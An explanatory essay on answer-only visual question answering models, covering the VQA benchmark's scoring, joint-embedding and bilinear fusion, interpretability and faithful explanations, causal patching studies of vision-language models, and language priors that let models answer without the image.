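# Answer-only visual question answering models and the search for explanations

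## The task, and why its systems returned only an answer

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. Given a photograph and a question such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", a program returns an answer, usually a word or a number. The task became popular around 2014 and 2015. By then neural networks had become good at naming objects in photographs and fairly good at processing sentences, so a problem that needed both skills seemed like the next thing to try. It also had an obvious use, since a blind person could ask what a picture on a web page shows.

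In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) released the benchmark that shaped the field. They took 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write three questions about each. They asked the workers to stump a smart robot that understands a lot about images, using questions any human could easily answer while looking at the scene. Answering "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" requires recognising the toppings and knowing which are meat. Answering "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" requires noticing something like glasses and knowing what they are for.

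### A score that needs only the answer

Ten other workers answered each question. Agrawal and colleagues asked them for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence", and told them to be matter-of-fact and leave out their opinions. Of the answers for the photographs, 89.32% were a single word and another 6.91% were two words.

Answers were deliberately kept short so that a program could grade them by checking whether they matched what people wrote. Full sentences were hard to grade this way. In the neighbouring field of image captioning, where a system writes a sentence describing a picture, automatic measures agreed poorly with human judges. FM-IQA, another dataset of the time, allowed full sentences, so its proposed evaluation required human judges. Kafle and Kanan (2016), in their review of the field, *Visual Question Answering*, thought this impractical for most research groups.

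If *n* of the ten annotators gave the same answer as the system, the system's score on that question is

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

so that three matching people are enough for full marks. Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues (2018), in *The Wisdom of MaSSeS*, give a handy example, a picture with the question "How is the veggies being cut?" Four annotators wrote "diced", two wrote "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife". By the formula "diced" earns 1, "cubed" earns 2/3, "with knife" earns 1/3, and an answer that nobody wrote earns nothing.

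The official scoring program instead leaves out each annotator in turn, scores the answer against the other nine, and averages the ten results. Two annotators wrote "cubed", so in the two rounds that leave one of them out, one match remains and the score is 1/3. In the other eight rounds, both matches remain and the score is 2/3. The average is (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.6. An answer with one matching annotator scores 0.3, one with three scores 0.9, and one with four or more scores 1.

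Scoring an answer by how many annotators gave it works tolerably for "What color are her eyes?" and badly for any question that calls for an explanation. Kafle and Kanan found a question that asks "Why would you say this woman is strong?" Five annotators answered "yes". The other five gave sensible answers, such as "headstand" and "can lift up on arms", but no two of them used the same words, so the nonsensical "yes" gets full marks and each sensible answer gets about a third. More than 59% of the "why" questions have no answer that three people share, so no answer to them can get full marks. Questions beginning with "why" make up only 1.20% of the set, and people who could see the picture scored 21.50% on them, against 83.30% overall.

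The more serious limitation is that an answer can earn full marks however the system reached it. Suppose two systems both answer "yes" to "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" One has detected peppers and mushrooms and no meat, while the other answers "yes" to nearly every question that begins with "Is this". Both get the same score, and the benchmark has no way to tell them apart. VQA's *Results Format Overview* specifies that each entry in a submitted results file holds a question's identification number and a string of text for the answer. The second system is plausible, since one of the networks in the 2015 paper scored about 50% without receiving the image.

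*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes this point about machine learning in general. The usual measures of performance need only a model's predictions and the correct labels, so if people also want an interpretation, they must care about something those measures leave out.

### What the systems did with an image and a question

The obvious system to build for a benchmark like this was an answer-only model, which outputs an answer without any reason, evidence or intermediate step. Nearly all of these models were neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called a vector, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple function to get the next vector.

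The best model in the 2015 paper used two networks side by side. The image network was VGGNet, which other researchers had already trained to name the object in a photograph. Agrawal and colleagues discarded the name and kept the output of the layer just before it, a vector of 4,096 numbers that summarizes the picture. Nobody assigned meanings to those numbers; VGGNet learned to compute whatever helped it tell one kind of object from another. The question network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a vector after each word. The model then merged the image and question vectors into one and passed the result through a few more layers.

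The last stage was a choice from a fixed list: the 1,000 most frequent answers in the data, which cover 82.67% of everything the annotators wrote. The network computes a raw score *s* for each answer on the list, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the list had just three answers, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model would return the first. Whatever happens in the earlier layers, all that ever comes out is an entry from the list. (Some early systems wrote their answers one word at a time instead, but they too had learned from short answers, and short answers are what they produced.)

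The network's weights come from training on triples of an image, a question and the right answer. For each triple, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right answer. The penalty is near zero when *p* is near 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. The procedure then shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to the next of some 370,000 questions. Neither the triples nor the penalty includes a reason for the answer. The procedure keeps a shift that lowers the penalty whether the network has become better at picking out mushrooms or "yes" is just a common answer.

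An early survey, *Visual Question Answering* (Wu, Teney and colleagues, 2016), sorted the field into four families. Joint embedding models, like the one just described, turn the image and the question into vectors in a shared space and compute the answer from the combination. Attention models add a step that weights regions of the image according to the question. Compositional models build a new network for each question from smaller networks that do separate tasks. Knowledge-base models use a structured database to look up facts that are not in the image, such as which animals are mammals. Many systems belong to more than one family.

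### The complaint

Wu and colleagues wrote of joint embedding systems, with or without attention, that "little insight is available as to how an output answer arises." They thought it debatable whether the step from the combined vectors to the answer involved any reasoning.

A month later, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), two of whom had worked on the 2015 benchmark paper, made the same complaint in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*. They found it "deeply unsatisfying" not to know why a VQA system predicts what it does, especially when it makes a glaring mistake. They wrote that, with rare exceptions, researchers were working on predictive performance and not on transparency, so users saw the systems as "inscrutable black boxes that cannot be understood or trusted".

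A black box, in this sense, is a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can see, but nobody can explain in understandable terms how it gets from one to the other. The 2015 model was a black box even though anyone with a copy could print every weight and intermediate vector, because they still wouldn't know why it answered "yes".

Even a correct answer can be of limited use without an explanation. Lipton compares the situation to a student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser names one conference without giving reasons. The conference may well be the best choice, but the student can't combine the adviser's knowledge with their own.

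Li, Fu and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Tell-and-Answer* that end-to-end VQA models "rarely provide any insight, apart from the answer". The survey *From Image to Language* (2023) makes a similar complaint about far larger models, including GPT-4, which it says raised accuracy "at the cost of model explainability".

### What people want when they ask for interpretability

What answer-only VQA systems lack is usually called interpretability. Lipton's main finding was that papers used the word constantly, seldom defined it, and meant different things by it. A decade later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it "an ill-defined concept". In work on VQA, the word refers to at least three separate requests.

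Some people who ask for an explanation want a mechanism that a person can follow. In Lipton's strictest version, someone could take the input and the model's weights and work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. A looser version requires only that each part of the model have a meaning one can state. No network with thousands of unnamed numbers in its vectors meets either standard. A model's size matters as much as its type. Lipton points out that a deep enough decision tree, a kind of model people tend to consider readable, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

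Another kind of explanation identifies the evidence behind a single answer. Goyal and colleagues used gradients and hid parts of the input to estimate which words of the question and which pixels of the image supported a particular prediction. Such evidence can be useful even when the mechanism is unknown. If hiding one corner of the photograph changes the answer, we know that corner mattered, but not what the network computed from it.

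The last is for the ability to predict what the model will answer and when it will be wrong. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested this on 280 Mechanical Turk workers. In one task, workers saw an image and a question and had to guess the exact answer an attention model would give. Workers without practice guessed correctly 21.27% of the time, less than the 31.43% they would have scored by always naming the model's most common answer to that question. Other workers first practised on 50 examples, seeing the model's real answer after each guess, and then scored 51.11% on 50 new images.

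The researchers also showed some workers the explanations then in use, which were heat maps of the image regions that mattered and bars for the model's confidence in its top answers. These made no statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them alone or with the feedback. The study used only seven questions and one model, so it doesn't rule out that other explanations could help. But the workers who learned to predict the model did so by treating it as a black box and watching its inputs and outputs. The researchers admit in a footnote that they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations when they tried the tasks themselves.

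Any system that gives reasons for its answers can mislead users about how it reached them. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a photograph of a skier. Asked what the person is doing, a model answers "skiing", and a second component adds that he is on a snowy hill wearing skis. This is a good reason to believe the answer, but it may not be why the model gave it. The model may have answered "skiing" only because most of the picture was white.

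Research on language uses the standard terms "plausible" for an explanation that people find convincing and "faithful" for one that correctly reports what produced the model's answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two properties apart because an explanation can have either without the other. If the whiteness of the picture produced the answer, the sentence about the skis is plausible but unfaithful, while "because the image is mostly white" would be faithful but would convince nobody that the man is skiing. Confusing the two does little harm with a holiday snapshot, but Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may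 be the worst outcome in that case.

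## Joint embedding: an answer computed from a fused vector

The joint embedding model that Agrawal and colleagues published with their benchmark first converts the photograph and the question into one vector each. VGGNet turns the photograph into 4,096 numbers, which the model rescales so that their squares add up to 1. A two-layer LSTM processes the question, with each word entering as a vector of 300 numbers. After the last word, each layer holds two vectors of 512 numbers, one for its current output and one for its longer-term memory. The model joins these four vectors end to end to represent the question as 2,048 numbers.

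The two vectors don't line up. They differ in length, and the seventh number of one has nothing to do with the seventh number of the other. So the model first converts both to 1,024 numbers. Write *v* for the rescaled image vector and *q* for the question vector:

$$a = \tanh(W_I v + b_I), \qquad c = \tanh(W_Q q + b_Q)$$

$W_I$ and $W_Q$ are tables of weights with 1,024 rows each. $W_I$ has 4,096 columns and $W_Q$ has 2,048. The *b*'s are lists of adjustable constants. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, so each number in *a* is a weighted sum of all 4,096 image numbers, squeezed into that range.

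The fusion is a multiplication, position by position:

$$f_i = a_i \times c_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 1024$$

The list *f* is the fused vector, and everything the model does afterwards starts from it alone. Two layers of 1,000 numbers each follow, and then a raw score for each of the 1,000 answers on the list:

$$h_1 = \tanh(W_1 f + b_1), \qquad h_2 = \tanh(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad s = W_3 h_2 + b_3$$

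Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the model returns the most probable answer. The five weight tables hold about 9.3 million numbers. Training adjusts these numbers and the LSTM's weights but leaves VGGNet unchanged.

Multiplying gives the question more control over the image than adding would. For example, one image number might rise with the amount of yellow in the picture, though real ones are rarely so easy to interpret. A question about colour could multiply that number by something near 1 to keep it, while a question about counting could multiply it by something near 0 to remove its effect. With addition, the question could only shift the number by the same amount for every picture.

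The model scored 57.75% on the benchmark's development test set, about seven points more than the same question network without the image.

### What the multiplication loses

A small example with three numbers in place of 1,024 shows why the fused vector is a poor place to look for reasons. Suppose one photograph and its question reach the fusion step as (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 1), and a different photograph with a different question arrives as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 5). Then

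$$(1,2,0)\odot(2,1,1) = (2,2,0), \qquad (2,1,0)\odot(1,2,5) = (2,2,0)$$

where ⊙ stands for multiplication position by position. (Real values lie between −1 and 1, but dividing all twelve numbers by ten gives the same coincidence.) The classifier receives (2, 2, 0) both times, so it computes the same intermediate numbers, the same scores and the same answer. Nobody who examines the fused vector can tell whether the first 2 came from a small image number and a large question number or the other way round. In the last position the image's 0 has wiped out the difference between a question number of 1 and one of 5.

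The fused vector therefore doesn't contain enough information to separate the image's contribution from the question's. But the example doesn't show that a trained model mixes up real questions, because with 1,024 positions and many decimal places, two unrelated cases will almost never match exactly. Training also penalises near-matches between cases that need different answers. Some matches are harmless, since two pictures of cats should both lead to "cat". The two separate vectors still exist one step earlier, where anyone running the model can print them.

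Fukui, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding*, suspected that position-by-position products were too crude to capture how images and questions relate. They turned to the outer product, which multiplies every image number by every question number. It separates the two cases:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&1\\4&2&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}2&4&10\\1&2&5\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

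Both tables have 2, 2, 0 on the diagonal, and the simpler product keeps only the diagonal. The outer product still loses some information, because doubling every image number and halving every question number leaves the table unchanged.

The difficulty is size. With 2,048 numbers on each side the table has about 4.2 million entries, and linking each entry to each of 3,000 possible answers would take 12.5 billion weights. Fukui and colleagues compressed the table to 16,000 numbers. Their method assigns every position of a vector a random slot and a random sign, and adds the signed numbers that land in the same slot. Applying this to the image vector and the question vector separately gives two short lists, *x′* and *q′*. A known mathematical identity then produces the compressed outer product without anyone writing out the full table:

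$$\Phi = \text{FFT}^{-1}\big(\text{FFT}(x') \odot \text{FFT}(q')\big)$$

FFT is the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm that makes this kind of combination cheap.

In their tests, on the same training data, adding the two vectors gave 56.50% accuracy, laying them end to end gave 57.49%, multiplying them element by element gave 58.57%, and the compressed outer product gave 59.83%. When the version that laid the vectors end to end was given extra layers, so that it had about as many weights as the compressed outer product version, it reached only 57.10%. But the compressed outer product is even harder to interpret, because each of its 16,000 numbers is a sum of roughly 260 products with randomly chosen signs.

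### Answers one word at a time

Not every early model chose from a list. In *Ask Your Neurons*, Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015) built one that writes its answer word by word. An LSTM receives the image vector at every step, together with the next word of the question. After the question mark it starts to produce words, and each word it produces becomes part of the next input:

$$\hat a_t = \arg\max_{a}\; p(a \mid x, q, \hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_{t-1})$$

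The model picks the most probable next answer word given the image *x*, the question *q* and the answer so far, and stops when that word is an end-of-answer marker. On DAQUAR, a small set of questions about indoor scenes, it answered 17.49% correctly, compared with 7.86% for the best earlier system and 50.20% for people.

Generating answers word by word did not produce explanations. The earlier system had used a semantic parser, a program that translates the question into a logical formula over predefined concepts. Malinowski and colleagues considered it an advantage that their model needed no such concepts. They neither imposed nor evaluated any particular representation of meaning, and let the model learn one in training. They therefore didn't have to write a list of concepts by hand, but there was also no list to consult afterwards.

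### The argument that such a model is a black box

The complaint about these models rests on an argument that people seldom spell out. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain an answer is to say, in terms a person understands, what about the picture and the question led to it.
2. In the 2015 model the picture and the question affect the answer only through the fused vector, so an explanation has to pass through those 1,024 numbers.
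3. Nobody gave the numbers a meaning. Training rewards right answers, and it has no preference for numbers that stand for something a person could name.
4. The layers after fusion mix all 1,024 numbers repeatedly, so one number's effect on the answer depends on the values of the others.
5. The model outputs the answer and nothing else.

Therefore the model is a black box.

The individual numbers mean little by themselves. Shuffling the 1,024 positions in both vectors in the same way, and the columns of $W_1$ to match, leaves the answer to every question unchanged, even though the 517th position now holds a different number.

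Anyone with a copy of the model can read every weight and repeat the calculation using the formulas above. This gives a complete and correct account of how the model computed its answer, but only as arithmetic. At one multiplication a second, the layers after the LSTM and VGGNet would take a person about 108 days without sleep. Even someone who finished, and found that "yes" had scored 7.1 and "no" 6.4 on a question about a vegetarian pizza, would have confirmed the answer without learning whether it depended on the mushrooms or on the words "Is this".

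Reading a model's weights is therefore not the same as explaining its answer. But the objection is right that access to the internals makes experiments possible. A researcher can change one internal number, run the rest of the model, and see whether the answer changes, which can't be done with a system available only through a web page.

The argument is weakest when it concludes that nobody can find a meaning in the numbers because nobody gave them one. A network may develop internal numbers that follow something recognisable because that helps it answer. The premises show only that the model comes without an explanation, and patient work could still supply one. Wu and colleagues claimed only that "little insight is available". Their reason was that a simple mapping, learned from many examples, leads from the combined features to the answer. Nobody in 2016 had looked very hard for an explanation.

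### The same design inside present models

The 2015 model is long obsolete, but its central idea survives in today's vision-language models, which are large models that take in images and text and generate text. Most of them still convert image features into a space that they share with language. Kuang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Language Understanding and Inference with MLLM in Visual Question Answering*, list sums, products and concatenation as the traditional ways of fusing an image with a question, and trace the field from there to these models.

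Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe the usual recipe. A vision encoder, the successor of VGGNet, produces one vector for each small patch of the image. A language model represents each piece of text, called a token, by a vector of its own. A projection, often a small network of two or three layers, converts each patch vector $v_i$ to the language model's format, and the model then processes a single sequence:

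$$x = [\,\text{proj}(v_1), \dots, \text{proj}(v_m),\; e_1, \dots, e_n\,]$$

where the *e*'s are the vectors of the text. The projection does the job that $W_I$ did in 2015. Krojer and colleagues trained only this projection, and kept both the vision encoder and the language model fixed. The resulting models wrote reasonable captions, with an average grade of 6.0 out of 10 from an automatic judge that gave 8.5 to a finished commercial-quality model.

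There is no longer a single fused vector. The language model passes the sequence through dozens of layers, and in each layer a position can take in information from the positions before it. Image and question therefore mix gradually, across many layers and positions, and the answer comes from the vector at the last position. The computation is far longer than in 2015, but it gives researchers a space in which many of the vectors already belong to known words, which the older model lacked.

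Krojer and colleagues used that space as a dictionary. They ran 2.99 million short descriptions of images through a language model and stored its vectors for the words in context. To decode an image patch, they found the stored vectors closest in direction to the patch's vector and read off the words. The vector for one patch of a church tower was near the vector for "clocks" in the phrase "large tower with clocks".

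They then had GPT-5 judge, for samples of 100 patches, whether any of the five nearest words fitted the picture. Its judgments matched those of human annotators well, though not perfectly, on 1,020 cases. Across 15 models and all the layers they examined, 68% of the image vectors passed. With two older methods, which compare image vectors with isolated words in the model's vocabulary, 32% and 24% passed. The test is lenient, because one fitting word out of five is enough and that word may name something elsewhere in the picture. Even so, the results are good evidence that vectors can have a meaning nobody assigned.

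A readable vector may still have no influence on the answer. Krojer and colleagues say they did not study whether what they decoded affects the model's behavior.

### Information that is present but unused

If a model calls a red traffic light green, its image vectors may have failed to record the red, or its later layers may have failed to use it. The wrong answer looks the same either way. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often each happens. They relied on the fact that most current models place the image before the question in the sequence, and each position takes in information only from earlier ones, so the image vectors can't depend on the question.

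The researchers took 6,074 photographs of objects labelled by colour, material and shape, and asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" At every layer, they checked whether the image vectors at the object's location ranked the right word ("red") above its competitors ("green", "blue"). A small classifier combined these scores and judged whether the visual evidence was present. In a separate test on labelled cases, it scored 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen at distinguishing present from absent evidence, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

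By this measure, LLaVA had encoded the necessary evidence in 84.4% of its errors, and Qwen in 70.0% of its errors. Because the classifier can be wrong, the researchers also computed conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, using pictures in which they had spoiled the object with noise. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a similar earlier result by Fu and colleagues, who found that reading the answer directly from the vision encoder's features worked better than asking the model.

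A classifier's success shows that the information is present in a form simple enough for the classifier to use, but not that the language model could have used it. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by forcing the text positions to put more weight on the object's part of the image. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which they had found evidence and 12% of those in which they had not. The difference supports their diagnosis, although about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained. For questions about colours, materials and shapes, researchers can now estimate whether an error began in the image vectors or after them, which they could not have learned from the answer alone.

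### Tracing the route to the answer

Decoding a vector reveals what it might contribute. To find out what a model actually uses, researchers swap parts of one run into another, a technique called causal patching. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, paired images that call for different answers to the same question, for instance a circle and a square with "What shape is this?" They ran the model on the circle, but replaced the vectors at chosen positions with those from the square's run. If the answer changed to "square", the replaced vectors carried the information that the model was using. They scored each swap as

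$$\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(\text{square}) - P_{\text{circle}}(\text{square})}{P_{\text{square}}(\text{square}) - P_{\text{circle}}(\text{square})}$$

where the subscript says which run the probability comes from. If "square" has a probability of 0.02 in the circle's run, 0.98 in its own and 0.74 after the swap, the score is 0.72 / 0.96 = 0.75. So the swapped vectors account for three quarters of the difference.

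The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B, and the key tests were repeated on other models and sizes. When the question asked what an object was, the last position took information directly from the image vectors. Replacing the vectors of the question's words in every layer left the answer in line with the original image in 100% of cases with drawn shapes and 96.7% with photographs. When the question asked where one object stood in relation to another, the information first moved into the vectors of the question's words, and the last position took it from there. The same replacement then changed the answer in 98% of cases with drawn shapes and 91.4% with photographs.

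For questions about an object's position in the picture, the model read drawings directly but took the detour through the question's words for 89.9% of photographs. Giving the model a fixed set of options to choose from shifted object naming towards the detour, although accuracy hardly changed.

An alternative to patching, often used by earlier researchers, is to block a route and check whether the model still gets the answer right. When Salazar and colleagues cut the direct route from the image to the last position, the model's accuracy at naming objects in photographs did not fall (it rose by 1.4 points), even though patching had shown that the model normally relies on this route. The model fell back on the copy of the information in the question's words. Blocking a route therefore shows whether a model can do without it, not whether the model normally uses it. Salazar and colleagues think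 this explains why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about similar tasks. Their experiments cover only single-token answers in three model families.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, applied patching to pictures that contradict what a model would expect. For example, a model shown a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder may answer "parrot". They studied eleven open models, which take in images in eight different ways. Some use a projection like the one above, Fuyu has no vision encoder, and Llama-3.2 keeps image vectors out of the text sequence and brings them in through separate layers. The researchers ran each model on a picture, then swapped in vectors from a greyscale copy, where the evidence for the unexpected object is weaker.

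In the early layers the swap mattered only at the image positions, and in the late layers it mattered mostly at the answer position. The shift happened between 53% and 74% of the way through the network in all eleven models. Much of the evidence then passed through a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions. In seven of the eight architectures, disabling the 20 most important heads reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the picture. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers reversed at most 6.5%.

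These results partly answer the old complaint. For this kind of question, researchers can say which part of the image mattered, roughly where in the network it influenced the answer, and which components carried that influence. Predicting or explaining a single answer is much harder. Vankadaru and DuTell fitted a formula based on how clear the image was and how strongly the model favoured the expected answer without the image. Both factors had effects in the predicted direction in nearly every model, but together they accounted for only 3% to 10% of the variation in which answer won. Amplifying the important heads, which should make a model follow the image, corrected 12% to 33% of the answers that had not matched it.

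They also tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, but only by altering the pictures and recording the answers. Patching requires access to a model's internal vectors, which the companies that run these three don't give outsiders.

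## Language priors: correct answers that do not depend on the image

A test that is much easier to run than patching is to withhold the image and count how many questions the model still answers correctly, which requires only the model's answers. Researchers call a model tested or trained without images a blind baseline, and the 2015 benchmark included several.

Agrawal and colleagues scored 29.66% on the test-dev set by answering "yes" to every question. They scored 37.54% by giving each question the most common answer for its type, which they determined from its first few words. The question network alone reached 50.39%, compared with 57.75% for the full model. Adding the image raised accuracy by only two points on yes/no questions (78.41% to 80.50%) and two on questions with a number as the answer, but by 13 on all other questions (30.03% to 43.08%).

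The researchers also asked people to answer without seeing the picture. They got 40.81% right on the test-standard set, compared with 83.30% for people who could see it. The blind network scored almost ten points higher than the people who couldn't see the picture, although the two test sets differ. Those people had only their general knowledge, while the network had trained on several hundred thousand questions and answers from the same benchmark, so it could learn what these workers tended to ask and reply.

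### What a question gives away

A language prior is a pattern that makes some answers likely from the question's wording alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports several in the 2015 data. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those that begin "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scored 87%.

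Models can answer some questions correctly without the image, partly because workers wrote the questions while looking at the photograph. People rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless there is one. *Yin and Yang* (2015) reports that always answering "yes" gets 68% of yes/no questions right, and that a network given only the question gets more than 78%.

A shortcut is a rule that produces right answers on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark's designers wanted to measure. A system that answers "tennis" because the question starts with "What sport is" takes a shortcut that exploits a language prior, which is a property of the data.

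Background knowledge is harder to separate from a prior. Bananas are usually yellow, so a blind model that answers "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" relies on a fact that holds outside the dataset. How often "tennis" is the answer to a question about sports, however, depends on which photographs Microsoft collected and which of them prompted workers to ask about a sport. A person who knows about bananas will guess "yellow" when the photograph is too dark to tell, but will still call a green banana green. A model that answers "yellow" for the green banana is using its knowledge as a shortcut.

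### From a right answer to a right reason

Anyone who treats a VQA score as a measure of how well a system sees relies on an inference like this:

1. The system gave the right answer.
2. A system can't get a question like this right without using the relevant evidence in the picture.
3. So the system used that evidence.

Step 2 is often false, and how much this matters depends on the prior. Suppose one system answers 90% of "What sport is" questions correctly by recognising the sport, and another always answers "tennis", which is right 41% of the time. A right answer then favours the first system by only about 2.2 to 1. On "Do you see a" questions, always answering "yes" is right 87% of the time, so a right answer favours even a perfect system over one that ignores the image and says "yes" by only 1.15 to 1.

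Whether a correct answer is evidence that a system used the image also depends on the answer itself. A correct "baseball" can't have come from the system that always answers "tennis". A correct "tennis" is slight evidence that the system didn't use the image, because the one that always answers "tennis" is certain to be right in that case, while a system that uses the image can still make mistakes.

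Researchers can repair the inference by testing directly whether a model's answers depend on the picture, or by collecting questions for which step 2 holds. Neither is enough on its own, because a model can depend on the picture and still use the wrong part of it, as when a model answers "skiing" because most of the photograph is white.

### How three models behaved in 2016

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tested three models in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*. The joint embedding model from 2015 scored 54.13% on the validation set. An attention model that led the public leaderboard in June 2016 scored 57.02%, and the compact outer product model of Fukui and colleagues, which also uses attention and won that year's challenge, scored 60.36%.

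The first test measured the models' accuracy on unfamiliar cases. For each test question and its picture, the researchers used the distance between fused vectors to find the most similar training examples, then compared that distance with the model's accuracy. The correlation was −0.41 for the model without attention and −0.42 for the attention model, so both tended to be less accurate on cases further from the training examples. For the challenge winner it was −0.14, which was not significant. Distance alone predicted about two thirds of the first two models' mistakes.

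They then measured how far the right answer lay from the answers in those similar training examples. This distance correlated more strongly with accuracy, at −0.62 for the first two models and −0.47 for the winner, which suggests that the models tended to repeat answers from training. One failure involved a photograph of green safety cones. The nearest training questions were about orange cones, and although "green" and "cone" both occurred in training, the model could not combine them.

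In the second test, the researchers fed the models progressively longer parts of each question, starting from the first word. Given half the question, the model without attention gave the same answer as it did for the whole question in 40% of cases, compared with 49% for the attention model and 45% for the winner. Each model's accuracy on half-questions was 67% to 74% of its accuracy on whole questions.

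The third test checked how often a model's answer changed across pictures, using the 263 questions that occur with at least 25 different pictures. The model without attention gave the same answer for at least half the pictures on 56% of these questions, compared with 42% for the attention model and 40% for the winner.

Giving the same answer repeatedly doesn't prove that a model ignores the picture. "What covers the ground?" appears in the data only with pictures of snow, because nobody would think to ask it otherwise, so "snow" is right every time. On questions where the models gave the same answer for just over half the pictures, their accuracy was above their average (73% against 60.36% for the winner). The third test therefore can't show whether a model ignores the picture or the question's answer seldom changes. An extra experiment still agreed with the main results, as adding the question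 to a picture-only input changed about 40% more of the answers than adding the picture to a question-only input.

Agrawal and colleagues did not regard any of this as a malfunction. They wrote that the behaviour is in some sense "correct", because the training objective is supposed to capture the statistics of the data. The penalty from training shows why. Take a model that can get nothing useful from the picture, and a question to which a fraction $f_k$ of the training examples have answer $k$. Its average penalty on that question is

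$$L = -\sum_k f_k \log p_k$$

and this is smallest when $p_k = f_k$ for every answer. The best such a model can do is to reproduce the frequencies, and it will then return the most common answer every time.

Training rewards a model for using the image only to the extent that this lowers the loss remaining after the model has learned how often each answer occurs. If half the answers to a yes/no question are "yes", a model that knows only the answer frequencies has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.69. If 87% are "yes", its loss is 0.39, so using the image can reduce it by much less.

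### Which words carried the answer

Cutting a question in half shows that the second half often didn't matter, but not which words in the first half did. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured this word by word with a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline, here the same picture with an empty question, and moves in small steps towards the real question. At every step it records how sensitive the answer's probability *F* is to each input number, and it adds up the results:

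$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the real question, $x'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 on the path from $x'$ to $x$. For example, suppose a question has two words, each either absent (0) or present (1), and the probability of the answer is $F = 0.1 + 0.6x_1 + 0.2x_1x_2$. The method gives the first word 0.7 and the second 0.1. These add up to 0.8, which is how much the probability rises from the empty question (0.1) to the full one (0.9). The scores always add up to the change in probability between the baseline and the real question.

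"Did the Model Understand the Question?" (Mudrakarta et al., 2018) applied Integrated Gradients to an attention model that scored 61.1% on the validation set. The method assigns each input word a share of the credit for the model's answer. When asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", the model correctly answered "very". Most of the credit went to a few words such as "how", and "symmetrical" got almost none. The researchers confirmed this by changing words with little credit, and the model still answered "very" when asked how spherical the bricks were or how fast they were speaking.

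Among questions that the model had answered correctly, replacing the subject with an irrelevant noun such as "copyrights" or "mornings" left the answer unchanged 75.6% of the time. Adding "in not a lot of words", a harmless phrase made of words that the model weighted heavily, before the question cut accuracy to 35.5%. Accuracy fell to 19% when a question counted as failed if any of three such phrases led to a wrong answer. By the same measure, phrases like "tell me", made of words that the model weighted lightly, reduced accuracy to 46.9%.

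Mudrakarta and colleagues found that the model kept 44.3% of its accuracy when given an empty question, and concluded that it relied largely on the image. That doesn't follow, because 44.3% of the original 61.1% accuracy is about 27%, and Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question scores 27.38% on the validation set. The model may have been using the image, but a constant answer would have done just as well. The experiments with substituted words are stronger evidence, because each one compares the model's answers before and after a change that ought to matter.

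### Pairing each question with a second picture

Goyal and colleagues tried to fix the questions instead. For each question, picture and answer in the 2015 data, they showed a worker the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new picture. The result, usually called VQA v2, has about 1.1 million picture-question pairs, nearly twice as many as before.

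A blind model sees only the question, so it must give the same answer for both pictures in a pair. If the correct answers differ, it can get at most one right. The answers have to be balanced for each question separately, because if "yes" and "no" were equally common only across the whole dataset, a model could still learn that questions beginning "Is there a clock" have the answer "yes" 98% of the time.

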